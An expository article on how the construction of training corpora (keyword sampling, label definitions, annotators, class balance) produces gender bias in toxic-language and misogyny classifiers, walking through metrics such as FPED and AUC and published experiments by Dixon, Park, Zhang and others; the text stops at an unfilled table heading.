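# How training data shapes the bias of toxic-language and misogyny classifiers

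## How a classifier learns from labelled text, and how its errors are measured

Toxic-language classifiers are programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to be abusive. Platforms and researchers use them when there are too many posts for people to read, sometimes to remove posts outright and sometimes to decide which ones a human moderator sees first. Toxicity is a broad label for rude, abusive or offensive text. Some classifiers detect only sexism (prejudice or stereotyping by sex, whether hostile or polite) or misogyny (hostility or contempt towards women).

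A toxic-language or misogyny classifier learns its rules from a training corpus, a collection of texts that people have labelled, for example as "toxic" or "not toxic". Two classifiers with identical code can therefore disagree about a sentence because they were trained on different corpora. They can also make opposite errors, with one flagging a harmless remark about women and the other missing an insult to women.

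### From text to score to label

A classifier turns a text into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats every text that scores above it as harmful. Training sets the weights inside the classifier that produce the score. The training program runs the labelled texts through the classifier, computes a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label, adjusts the weights a little to lower the average penalty, and repeats. For N texts x with labels y, a classifier f with weights θ and a penalty ℓ, the goal is

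θ* = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A word lowers the penalty if its presence helps to predict the label, whether the word is itself an insult or just tends to appear near insults, because this expression takes no account of meaning. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding such shortcuts, defines a spurious correlation as any case where the probability of a label given some attribute of the text differs from the label's overall probability in the training data. Taken literally, this definition includes slurs, which do carry information about abuse, so someone still has to judge which correlations are unwanted. A trained classifier may also rely on only some of the correlations available to it, so word counts from a corpus can identify possible shortcuts, but only a test of the classifier can confirm that it uses them.

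In an invented example, corpora A and B each contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts, and 100 posts in each corpus contain the word "women".

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts with "women" | 80 | 10 |
| Harmless posts with "women" | 20 | 90 |
| Log-odds of harm, given "women" | ln(80/20) = 1.39 | ln(10/90) = −2.20 |
| Score of "Women deserve equal pay" | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless posts. Simple classifiers add a baseline and the weights of a post's words on this scale, then convert the total z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In corpus A, the posts without "women" give a baseline of ln(920/980) = −0.06, and "women" has a weight of 1.45, so the total is 1.39 and the score is 0.8. In corpus B, the baseline is 0.08 and the weight is −2.28, so the total is −2.20 and the score is 0.1. If no other word carries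 weight, "Women belong in the kitchen" gets the same score as the sentence about equal pay. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier trained on corpus A flags both sentences, including the harmless one about equal pay. The classifier trained on corpus B flags neither, so it misses the harmful one about the kitchen.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models how a corpus could come to look like A through selective discarding. Suppose that half of the posts with "women" in a neutral pool are harmful, and that the collector discards each harmless one with probability r. For every 100 harmful posts, 100(1 − r) harmless ones remain, so the harmful share becomes 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.75, the share is 0.8, as in corpus A. The collector may not intend this, since looking for posts mainly where people are fighting would have much the same effect. Collecting more posts in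 the same way would not correct the share, only bring it more precisely to 0.8.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether trained models use such correlations, including mild ones. They gave single words to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Words strongly tied to a class in the training data raised the model's probability for that class by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with weakly tied words. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural. The task was also not abuse detection.

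Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) give a more direct demonstration for abuse in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They trained a simple classifier on a widely used corpus of tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, in which many of the sexist tweets are about women as football commentators. They then ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but human readers found at most 5% to be abusive. "Football" names no group of people, so the problem is not limited to words about identity.

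### Four ways in which corpora differ

Corpora differ in how their builders collected the texts, what the labels mean, who assigned them, and what share of the texts is harmful.

A random sample of posts contains little abuse, so most corpus builders search for it. Of the 135 corpora that Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate*, 73 used keyword sampling, which means searching for posts that contain chosen words. Others took posts from chosen pages or users, and many combined methods. Each of these methods can make an irrelevant feature of the posts correlate with the label. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, Wiegand and colleagues found that the search term "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. More than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, so a classifier could do well on that corpus by learning those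 two users' habits.

Wang and colleagues found no stated definition of the label for 23 of the 135 corpora, a borrowed definition for 71 and an original one for 41. Later users often merge the original labels into a yes-or-no label, and how they do so can change the training data considerably. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) uses a corpus whose annotators chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither. It counts a tweet as hate if most annotators chose hate, or if most chose offensive and at least one chose hate. The second group makes up 69.8% of the resulting hate class. A team that required a majority for hate would train on fewer than a third as many hateful tweets from the same annotations.

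More than half of the corpora in Wang and colleagues' survey include no demographic details about their annotators. In an earlier review of 63 corpora, *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) counted 28 that relied on experts or trained workers and 21 that relied on crowd workers; only 16 came with detailed labelling guidelines. The labels depend partly on who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a study in which annotators who scored higher on a questionnaire scale of racist beliefs tended to let anti-Black language pass and to see toxicity in posts written in African American English. Majority voting then hides the disagreement between annotators. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that if three out of five annotators see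 no hate in a post, the classifier trains on the label "not hate" even though opinion was split 60 to 40.

The share of harmful texts in Vidgen and Derczynski's 63 corpora averages 36.7% and ranges from 1% to 100%. They estimate that the share in ordinary online text is probably under 1%. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day and found 0.7% hateful on average. The 36.7% also includes merely offensive posts, which were several times as common as hate in the random tweets, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The gap is still large, and it affects a classifier's baseline score. A corpus with 36.7% harmful texts has overall log-odds of −0.55, and one with 0.7% has −4.95. A text with no informative words would score about 0.37 after training on the first corpus and 0.007 after training on the second. The share of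 harmful texts also affects how many of a classifier's flags are correct, which complicates any comparison across datasets.

Published corpora tend to differ in several of these ways at once. When classifiers trained on two different corpora disagree, the corpora may well be the reason, but it is much harder to tell which difference between them caused the disagreement.

### Error rates, equality differences and AUC

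Every measure of error starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful texts that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful texts that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless texts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless texts that it passes. From these come two error rates:

- False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.
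- False-negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful texts that it misses.

Many papers report F1 instead. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct, and recall is TP / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − FNR. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

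These numbers do not show whose texts the classifier gets wrong. To measure that, researchers mostly use methods from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Dixon and colleagues start from the idea that every classifier should have one bias, which is to give toxic text higher scores. They call bias unintended when the classifier performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. An identity term is a word such as "woman", "gay" or "Muslim" that names a group and is not abusive in itself. They distinguish unintended bias from unfairness, which depends on how the classifier is used. For example, a classifier that scores every comment with the word "gay" too high does harm if a website deletes high-scoring comments. If moderators only review high-scoring comments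 first, the comments with the word "gay" might even appear sooner than others.

To put a number on unintended bias, they compute the error rates separately for the texts that contain each term t and add up the distances from the overall rate:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPED is the false-positive equality difference, and FNED is the false-negative equality difference. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of harmless sentences about women and 10% of harmless sentences about men, with equally many of each. The overall rate is 20%, and FPED = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With two groups of equal size, FPED equals the gap between their false-positive rates. It does not show the direction of the gap, so it would also be 0.2 if the rates for women and men were swapped. Nor does it reflect the overall level of error, since a classifier that flags half of the harmless sentences about each sex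 has an FPED of 0. The sum also grows with the number of terms, so an FPED over fifty terms cannot be compared with one over two.

Error rates also depend on the threshold. For each model, Dixon and colleagues used the equal-error-rate threshold, where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, and calculated it on ordinary comments.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUC can miss bias when it is calculated separately for each group of comments. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up classifier that scores all comments with the word "short" too high, toxic or not. The AUC within the "short" comments is still 0.93, the same as for comments with "tall" or "average".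 It falls to 0.79 only when all the comments are pooled, because harmless "short" comments then outrank toxic comments about other people.

Several of the same researchers later built measures around this cross-group comparison in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). One of them, BPSN AUC, measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments from the rest of the data above harmless comments that mention a group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, applied it to a language model trained on 160,000 comments from news sites. The overall AUC was 0.940, while the BPSN AUC was 0.880 for comments that mention women, 0.865 for men and 0.764 for Black people, though the last figure is based on only 146 comments. The problem that Dixon and colleagues described persists in newer models,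 and in this corpus it is slightly worse for men than for women.

### An experiment on Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues also changed a training corpus and observed how the errors changed. The corpus held 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

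This may be because "gay" was overrepresented in toxic comments, occurring in 3% of them but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a held-out sample were toxic, so roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. The identity term "feminist" had no such skew, occurring in 0.05% of both toxic comments and all comments. The classifiers were neural networks that could in principle have learned to tell "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description, but with so few harmless uses in the corpus, training did little to push them to do so.

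To add harmless uses of the most skewed terms, the team took passages from Wikipedia articles until the balance of toxic and non-toxic texts for those terms matched the corpus as a whole. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 passages, under 4% of the size of the corpus. They assumed that encyclopedia text is not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were non-toxic. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead. They trained each of the three models ten times, using the same architecture for all of them.

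To measure bias, they wrote templates, which are sentence patterns with a slot for an identity term. "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever term fills the slot, and "I hate all [identity]" is toxic. Combining about fifty terms with a range of patterns gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic.

| | Original corpus | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
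|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| FPED, templates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED, templates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The FPED values are presumably totals over the ten training runs, since about fifty gaps of at most 1 each cannot add up to 74 in a single run. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 0.15 to about 0.11.

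In the control, extra text alone did not reduce the bias, so the 29% fall in FPED comes from what the added passages contained. This supports the claim that the skew in the corpus was a cause of the false positives. Most of the FPED remained after balancing, however, so it is unclear how much of the bias the skew explains. Article prose may be too unlike talk-page comments to offset what the classifier learns from them, or the remaining bias may have other sources.

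### Why an ordinary test set hides the skew, and what a probe does instead

Researchers usually test a classifier on part of the corpus that they set aside before training. Dixon and colleagues did this too, and the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, while the bias on the templates fell by more than a quarter. The three models would have seemed equally good on the ordinary test set alone.

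Park, Shin and Fung (2018) explain in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that a test set can hide a classifier's bias because it follows the same biased distribution as the training data. Suppose the test set has the same make-up as corpus A. The classifier flags all 100 posts containing "women" and is right about 80 of them, so the shortcut seems accurate. The 20 mistakes add only 2 percentage points to the overall FPR because there are 1,000 harmless posts. But among harmless posts that mention women, the FPR is 100%.

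The same happens with real corpora. Wiegand and colleagues measured a classifier's macro-F1 at 80.5 on held-out parts of the Waseem and Hovy corpus. When they deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse, such as "football" and "commentator", the score fell to 74.7, so part of it had depended on those words. On five other corpora, the classifier scored only 53.0 to 61.7.

Testing on another corpus exposes the problem, but that corpus has its own skews and label definitions. Researchers can avoid this by using a probe, a fixed set of inputs that they give to several classifiers to compare their errors. Templates are the most tightly controlled kind of probe, because two sentences from one template differ in a single word, so any difference in score must come from that word. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) still uses templates, swapping identity terms to test current language models.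 Other probes use real tweets or comments, which are more natural but contain many words that could have caused a given score.

Template sentences are short and stilted, they cover only the terms someone thought to list, and half of those in Dixon and colleagues' set are toxic by design, so a classifier's error rate on them does not predict its error rate on a live website. Templates are better suited to comparing classifiers than to grading any one of them. Even then, a difference in errors points to the training data only if the classifiers are otherwise alike. If one is a small network from 2018 and the other a large language model, the difference in errors will reflect differences between the models as well as between their corpora.

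## The same gender templates tested on models from two tweet corpora

Park and colleagues trained classifiers on two corpora of tweets, one labeled for sexism and one labeled for any kind of abuse, and tested them all on the same template sentences about women and men. They ran the same code on both corpora and averaged ten training runs per model, so a large difference between the two groups of classifiers has to come from the corpora.

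The sexism corpus holds about 18,000 tweets, 33% of them labelled sexist. It combines the tweets behind *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) with a smaller set that Waseem published the same year. Park and colleagues left out the tweets labelled racist. The abuse corpus holds 60,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. Crowd workers labelled them "abusive" (11%), "hateful" (7.5%), "spam" (22.5%) or "none" (59%). Park and colleagues merged the abusive and hateful tweets into one positive class, 18.5% of the total, and treated everything else as harmless.

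The probe consists of 1,152 sentences in 576 pairs that differ only in the gender word, such as "You are a good woman" and "You are a good man". Other patterns include "I hate [identity term]" and "Being [identity term] is [adjective]". Words such as "disgusting", "filthy" and "stupid" make a sentence abusive, and words such as "nice", "great" and "love" make it harmless.

The team tried three neural networks, in case the result depended on the type of model. A CNN (convolutional neural network) scans a text a few words at a time and keeps the strongest signal that each of its filters finds. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) reads the words in order and updates a running summary. The third network is a GRU that reads in both directions and learns to give some words more weight, or "attention", than others. All three represent words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The embeddings either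 started out random or were pre-trained on other text (word2vec on Google News, fastText on Wikipedia), which gives words with similar uses similar numbers.

### A gap of 26 points and a gap of 2

The CNN with word2vec embeddings gave these results:

| | Sexism corpus | Abuse corpus |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, the corpus's own test set | 0.906 | 0.956 |
| AUC, templates | 0.635 | 0.999 |
| FPED, templates | 0.263 | 0.021 |
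| FNED, templates | 0.305 | 0.002 |

The false-positive rates for women and men are thus 26 percentage points apart after training on the sexism corpus and 2 points apart after training on the abuse corpus. The bias was always towards flagging female terms. Classifiers trained on the sexism corpus flagged harmless sentences about women, such as "You are a good woman", as sexist more often than the same sentences about men.

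The contrast held for all nine combinations of network and embedding. FPED ranged from 0.136 to 0.365 with the sexism corpus and from 0.001 to 0.045 with the abuse corpus, so the lowest value with the sexism corpus was three times the highest value with the abuse corpus.

The model mattered too, though less. With the sexism corpus, the CNN and the attention network, which can pick out single words, had larger false-positive gaps than the plain GRU whichever embeddings they used. Pre-trained embeddings also widened the gap in every network. In the plain GRU, FPED rose from 0.136 with random embeddings to 0.254 with word2vec. Pre-trained embeddings pick up gender stereotypes from the news and encyclopedia text behind them, but they seem to amplify a skew in the sexism corpus and do little harm without one. With the abuse corpus, the same embeddings never produced an FPED above 0.037.

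### Where the sexist tweets came from

Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms over two months. Some were slurs, such as "feminazi", and others came from arguments about feminism, such as "notallmen" and "WomenAgainstFeminism". Another was "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose viewers often posted sexist remarks about the female contestants. The search returned 136,052 tweets, and they labelled 16,914 of them, 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

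Waseem and Hovy expected the search to bring in harmless uses of the same words, and it did, but "women", "girls" and "female" were still among the ten most frequent words in the sexist tweets. They also trained a simple classifier on short strings of letters. The strings that pointed most strongly to sexism included pieces of a gendered slur, as well as "wom", "girl", "fem" and "kat" (a contestant on the show was called Kat). So the first classifier trained on this corpus already treated ordinary words for women as signs of sexism, two years before Park and colleagues tested for this bias.

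Some of the labels made this worse. Waseem and Hovy had a gender studies student review their annotations, and 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. Nearly all of the reviewer's changes were to "neither". Waseem and Hovy had labelled one disputed tweet, "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR", as sexist, a label they often preferred when context was missing. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that about 13.6% of the sexist tweets mention the cooking show.

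Waseem's second set contains 6,909 tweets, of which 2,876 were already in the first, according to *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020). Its labels are also doubtful. *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2019) gives examples of harmless tweets labelled sexist in Waseem's data, including one asking how to promote gender equality without sounding like a "feminazi". A classifier trained on such a tweet learns to associate the word "gender" with sexism.

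Founta and colleagues instead started from a random sample of tweets and then raised the share of abuse in it. Wiegand and colleagues compared the result with the Waseem and Hovy corpus by ranking words by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often a word appears with a label than chance would predict. In the Founta corpus, the ten words most closely tied to abuse are all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, the list begins with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". At least 76% of the abusive tweets in the Founta corpus contain a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 44% in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. A classifier can therefore do well on the Founta corpus by learning swear words, but on the Waseem and Hovy corpus it needs other cues, and words for women are an obvious one.

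### A few prolific accounts

Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts posted most of the sexist tweets. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) tested how much this matters for two published neural classifiers with reported F1 scores above 93%. After they corrected errors in the original evaluations, the macro-F1 scores fell to 73 and 80. They then divided the tweets so that no account appeared in both the training set and the test set, and the scores fell to 44 and 35, even though the task now had two classes instead of three. The classifiers detected 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets in this new test set.

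The corpus may contain the words of more people than the number of accounts suggests. One of the two accounts had the name "Yes You're Sexist", and "not", "sexist" and "#notsexist" are among the most frequent words in the sexist tweets. Klubička and Fernández found that about 30% of the hateful tweets contain "RT", which marks a repost. Some of these reposts object to the tweet they repeat. The account may well have been used to expose other people's sexism. If so, the classifier learned from many writers, but only from remarks that one person chose to expose.

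Arango and colleagues also tried a remedy, allowing at most 250 tweets per account in each class and adding hateful tweets from another corpus. On HatEval, a 2019 corpus about hatred of women and immigrants, F1 on the hateful class rose from 21 to 53 for one classifier and from 22 to 62 for the other, with half as many training tweets as before. They take this as evidence that the distribution of tweets across authors matters, and it probably does. But the change also raised the share of hateful tweets in the training data from 32% to 42% and brought in new kinds of hate. The two classifiers wrongly flagged 4% and 7% of HatEval's harmless tweets before the change and 58% and 68% after it, so much of the improvement came from flagging more tweets of every kind, hateful or not. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether limiting the tweets per account weakens the link between "woman" and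 sexism.

### Which difference between the corpora matters

Park and colleagues suggest that the abuse corpus produced less bias because it is larger, has better balanced classes and was collected more systematically. Their experiment cannot separate these causes because the two corpora differ in all three ways, and also in their labels. They did not, for example, retrain on only 18,000 tweets from the abuse corpus to test the effect of size.

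Size is a weak explanation, because adding more tweets with the same skew would not remove the skew. Balance is a puzzling one, because the abuse corpus is the less balanced of the two, with 18.5% positive tweets against 33% in the sexism corpus. The 33% may also be too high. In Waseem and Hovy's original counts, sexist tweets make up 23% of the total once the racist ones are removed, while sexist and racist tweets together make up 32% of the full corpus. A later team that followed the same procedure got 24.7%. Park and colleagues may have calculated their figure before removing the racist tweets, in which case the corpora differ less in balance than they seem to.

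Collection is a more plausible explanation, though its effect may be smaller than Wiegand and colleagues' comparison implies, because their corpora came from different websites. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) removed that difference by drawing random samples and topic-word samples from the same collection of comments. A classifier's F1 on the abusive class was 66 with random sampling and 52 with topic words in Wikipedia comments, and 34 and 29 in comments from news sites. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect on both, but the choice of website made a bigger difference. Park and colleagues' corpora both come from Twitter, so the website cannot explain their result. However, Razo and Kübler measured only how well classifiers detected abuse, so their experiment does not show how much sampling contributes to gender bias.

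The templates' labels also suit only one of the two corpora. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, rebuilt the templates and printed their labels, which depend on whether a sentence is offensive, not whether it is sexist. "You are a disgusting man" counts as abusive, but a tweet like that would probably be labelled "neither" in the sexism corpus. Waseem and Hovy's positive classes cover only sexism and racism, as the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) points out, so other kinds of hate fall outside them. A classifier trained on this corpus can therefore apply the definition it learned correctly and still get a false negative on the templates.

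A classifier that detected hostility to women perfectly would score every insulting sentence about women 1 and everything else 0. On the templates, its false-negative rate would be 0 for women and 1 for men, so its FNED would be 1, the highest possible value for two groups of equal size. Its FPED would be 0. Its AUC would be only 0.75, because half of the insulting sentences would score higher than all the harmless ones and the other half would tie with them.

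Even a good sexism classifier would therefore likely have a high FNED on these templates, so the 0.305 in the table is poor evidence of bias. The FPED of 0.263 is much better evidence, since "You are a good woman" is harmless under either definition. The difference in definitions partly explains the low AUC, but 0.635 is still well below what the imaginary classifier would achieve.

Even the FPED may be partly affected by the problem. Park and colleagues used the equal-error-rate threshold but do not specify which texts they calculated it on. If they used the templates, the low scores for insults to men would have lowered the threshold, putting more harmless sentences about women above it.

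The near-perfect AUC of the abuse classifiers should also be read with caution. The templates express abuse through open insults, as do most of the abusive tweets in the Founta corpus. An AUC of 0.999 shows that the classifier recognises words like "filthy" next to either gender word, but not whether it would detect a sexist remark that contains no insult.

### Changing the sexism corpus instead of replacing it

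Park and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias of the classifiers trained on the sexism corpus, and these experiments isolate its cause better than the comparison between corpora does. They tested three methods:

- Gender swapping adds copies of the training tweets in which male words replace their female equivalents and the other way round. The labels stay the same. A sexist tweet about "girls" gains a twin about "boys", so neither word predicts the label better than the other.
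- Debiased embeddings are word2vec embeddings from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
- In what the team calls bias fine-tuning, the network trains on the abuse corpus first. It then receives a new output layer and trains on the sexism corpus at a slower rate.

The results for the plain GRU with word2vec embeddings were:

| | AUC, own test set | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
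|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Abuse corpus first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| All three methods | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

Gender swapping alone cut FPED by 84% in this network, by 68% in the attention network and by 60% in the CNN. It kept the original tweets, with the same topics, authors and doubtful labels, and mainly changed the link between gender words and labels. This is the paper's best evidence that the link caused most of the false-positive gap.

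Debiased embeddings did not help by themselves and slightly raised FPED in all three networks. In the GRU, combining them with gender swapping reduced FNED by 98% and FPED by 89%, but lowered AUC on the corpus's own test set by 1.4 points. Using all three methods lowered AUC by 2 to 4 points, depending on the network. Some loss is expected because that test set shares the skew of the training data.

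The table also shows that the low AUC and the gender gap, which the first comparison did not separate, are different problems. After gender swapping with debiased embeddings, the GRU treats women and men almost alike, but its AUC on the templates is only 0.667, so it still cannot reliably tell "nice" from "nasty". Training on the abuse corpus first raised the AUC to 0.761 but left most of the gender gap. The low AUC therefore seems to come largely from the lack of ordinary insults among the positive examples in the sexism corpus, and the gap from the skew in that corpus's gender words.

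Swapping can produce nonsense such as "He gives birth", as Zhang and colleagues point out. It also changes what the label means, since a stereotype about women is still labelled sexist when "men" replaces "women", whether or not anyone holds that stereotype about men. And it makes the two words equal without making either neutral. If "women" was associated with sexism before the swap, "men" may now be too, and FPED would not reveal this.

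### Reweighting, and results that change with the dataset

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the text alone and changes how much each training example counts. They assume a fair distribution in which the label does not depend on the group that a text mentions, and treat the real corpus as a distorted sample from it. To undo the distortion, they multiply the training penalty for a text with label y that mentions group z by the weight

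w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here P(y | z) is the share of the corpus's texts about group z that have label y. Q(y) is the share of all texts that should have label y, and they set it to the corpus's overall share. In the invented corpus A of the previous section, half of all posts are harmful, but 80 of the 100 posts with "women" are. Each of those 80 would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of the 20 harmless ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The harmful and harmless posts with "women" would then each have a total weight of 50, so the word would no longer predict the label.

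They tested this with another type of recurrent network, 12,097 of the sexism tweets (some had disappeared from Twitter) and 76,497 template sentences. Reweighting lowered FPED from 0.147 to 0.057, and gender swapping lowered it to 0.047. Reweighting gave a higher AUC than gender swapping on the templates (0.686 against 0.651) but a lower one on the corpus's own test set (0.897 against 0.911). The unchanged model scored 0.920 on that test set. Debiased embeddings alone reduced FPED to 0.049, although they had raised it in Park and colleagues' experiments. The reason is unclear because the two teams used different networks and different standard embeddings.

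The assumption behind the weights is more plausible for general toxicity than for sexism. Even in a random sample of tweets, remarks about women would probably be sexist more often than remarks about men, because most sexism is about women. Reweighting removes this real correlation along with the effects of the search terms.

The benefit of reweighting also varied between corpora. It cut FPED by 61% on the sexist tweets, by 35% on the Wikipedia comments of Dixon and colleagues, and by 97% on 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the Wikipedia experiment used a different network and the templates for both comment corpora covered about fifty groups instead of two.

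Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, varied the corpus and the model more systematically. They combined six ways of turning text into numbers with six types of classifier and trained every combination on three corpora: Waseem and Hovy's tweets, HatEval, and Davidson and colleagues' 2017 corpus of hateful and offensive tweets. They then tested all the classifiers on the same 10,728 template sentences with 24 words for women and men. Their FPED is an average over the 24 words, so it is not comparable with Park and colleagues' figures. It also includes differences between words for the same sex, such as "wife" and "girl".

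In their results, the most biased corpus depends on the text features. These are the FPED values for logistic regression, the simplest of their classifiers:

| Text features | Waseem and Hovy | HatEval | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| fastText embeddings | 0.232 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| RoBERTa (a pre-trained language model) | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.128 |

The Davidson corpus looks by far the worst of the three with word counts but the best with fastText embeddings, where Waseem and Hovy's looks the worst. Park and colleagues found the sexism corpus more biased with every network and every embedding, but they compared only two very different corpora. When corpora are more similar, another model could easily reverse a ranking based on a single model.

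Zhang and colleagues had warned that a useless classifier can have a perfect equality score, and Nascimento and colleagues ran into this problem. Many of their sentences come from a test suite of deliberately difficult cases, and hardly any combination separated hateful from harmless sentences much better than chance. One of the worst was a set of boosted decision trees that used word counts from the Waseem and Hovy corpus. It had an AUC of 0.832 on the corpus's own test set but an average AUC of 0.500 on the templates. Its FPED and FNED on the templates were both 0.000 because it made practically the same decision about every sentence.

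## Three misogyny corpora and the words each one teaches

In *Is My Model Biased?* (2021), Godoy and Tommasel drew the words they tested from the corpora, whereas makers of templates choose them in advance. They trained the same five algorithms on three misogyny corpora, looked for the words that each corpus had linked to misogyny, and then checked whether those words caused errors.

### Tweets, video comments and dictionary definitions

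The tweets come from a 2018 competition at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology that also set this task in English. The English training set has 4,000 tweets, 45% of them misogynistic. The organisers collected tweets by searching for insults, watching the accounts of likely targets such as well-known feminists, and downloading the past tweets of users whose profiles declared a hatred of women (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2018, *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*). A tweet could contain an insult without being labelled misogynistic. One of the paper's examples of a non-misogynistic tweet calls a male footballer a "bitch".

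TRAC-2 is a corpus of YouTube comments from a 2020 workshop. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression*, collected the comments in India from videos likely to attract misogyny, such as women's fashion videos and news about violent crimes involving women. Godoy and Tommasel trained on 4,263 English comments and counted 309 of them (7%) as misogynistic, while Bhattacharya and colleagues give 393 for a set of the same size. The label in TRAC-2 is "gendered" rather than "misogynistic", and it covers attacks on gay and transgender people as well as most sexual swearing, whoever the target is.

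Urban Dictionary is a website where users define slang. In *Data set for automatic detection of online misogynistic speech*, Lynn, Endo and colleagues (2019) labelled 2,285 of its definitions, 45% of them as misogynistic. Godoy and Tommasel trained on 1,599 of these and tested on the rest. Every definition contained at least one of 51 words associated with misogyny. In *A Comparison of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Misogynistic Speech*, Lynn, Endo and colleagues explain that harmless uses of such words should help a classifier tell true positives from false ones. That is sensible, but the filter does not balance each word's misogynistic and harmless uses. It also let through 951,978 of the site's 2.6 million definitions, so some of the 51 words must be very common.

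### Suspect words in the corpus and in the classifier

Both of Godoy and Tommasel's word measures come from Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*. "Skewed occurrence across classes" needs only the corpus:

1. Count how often each word occurs, and how many harmful and how many harmless texts contain it.
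2. Drop rare words, and words that appear in no more harmful texts than harmless ones.
3. Rank the rest by the number of texts that contain them, and then by the harmful share of those texts.

The other measure, "skewed predicted class probability", needs only the trained classifier. The researcher gives it a text that consists of a single word w and reads off

SPCPD(w) = the highest probability of any class except the neutral one

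With one harmful class, this is the score for w. A word counts as suspect if it scores above a threshold, usually about 0.5. Anyone who can send text to a classifier can run this test, using the same word as a very short probe for every classifier.

Godoy and Tommasel reduced words to their stems, so "femal" stands for "female" and "females". These are the top five words on each measure, written out in full:

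| | EVALITA tweets | TRAC-2 comments | Urban Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
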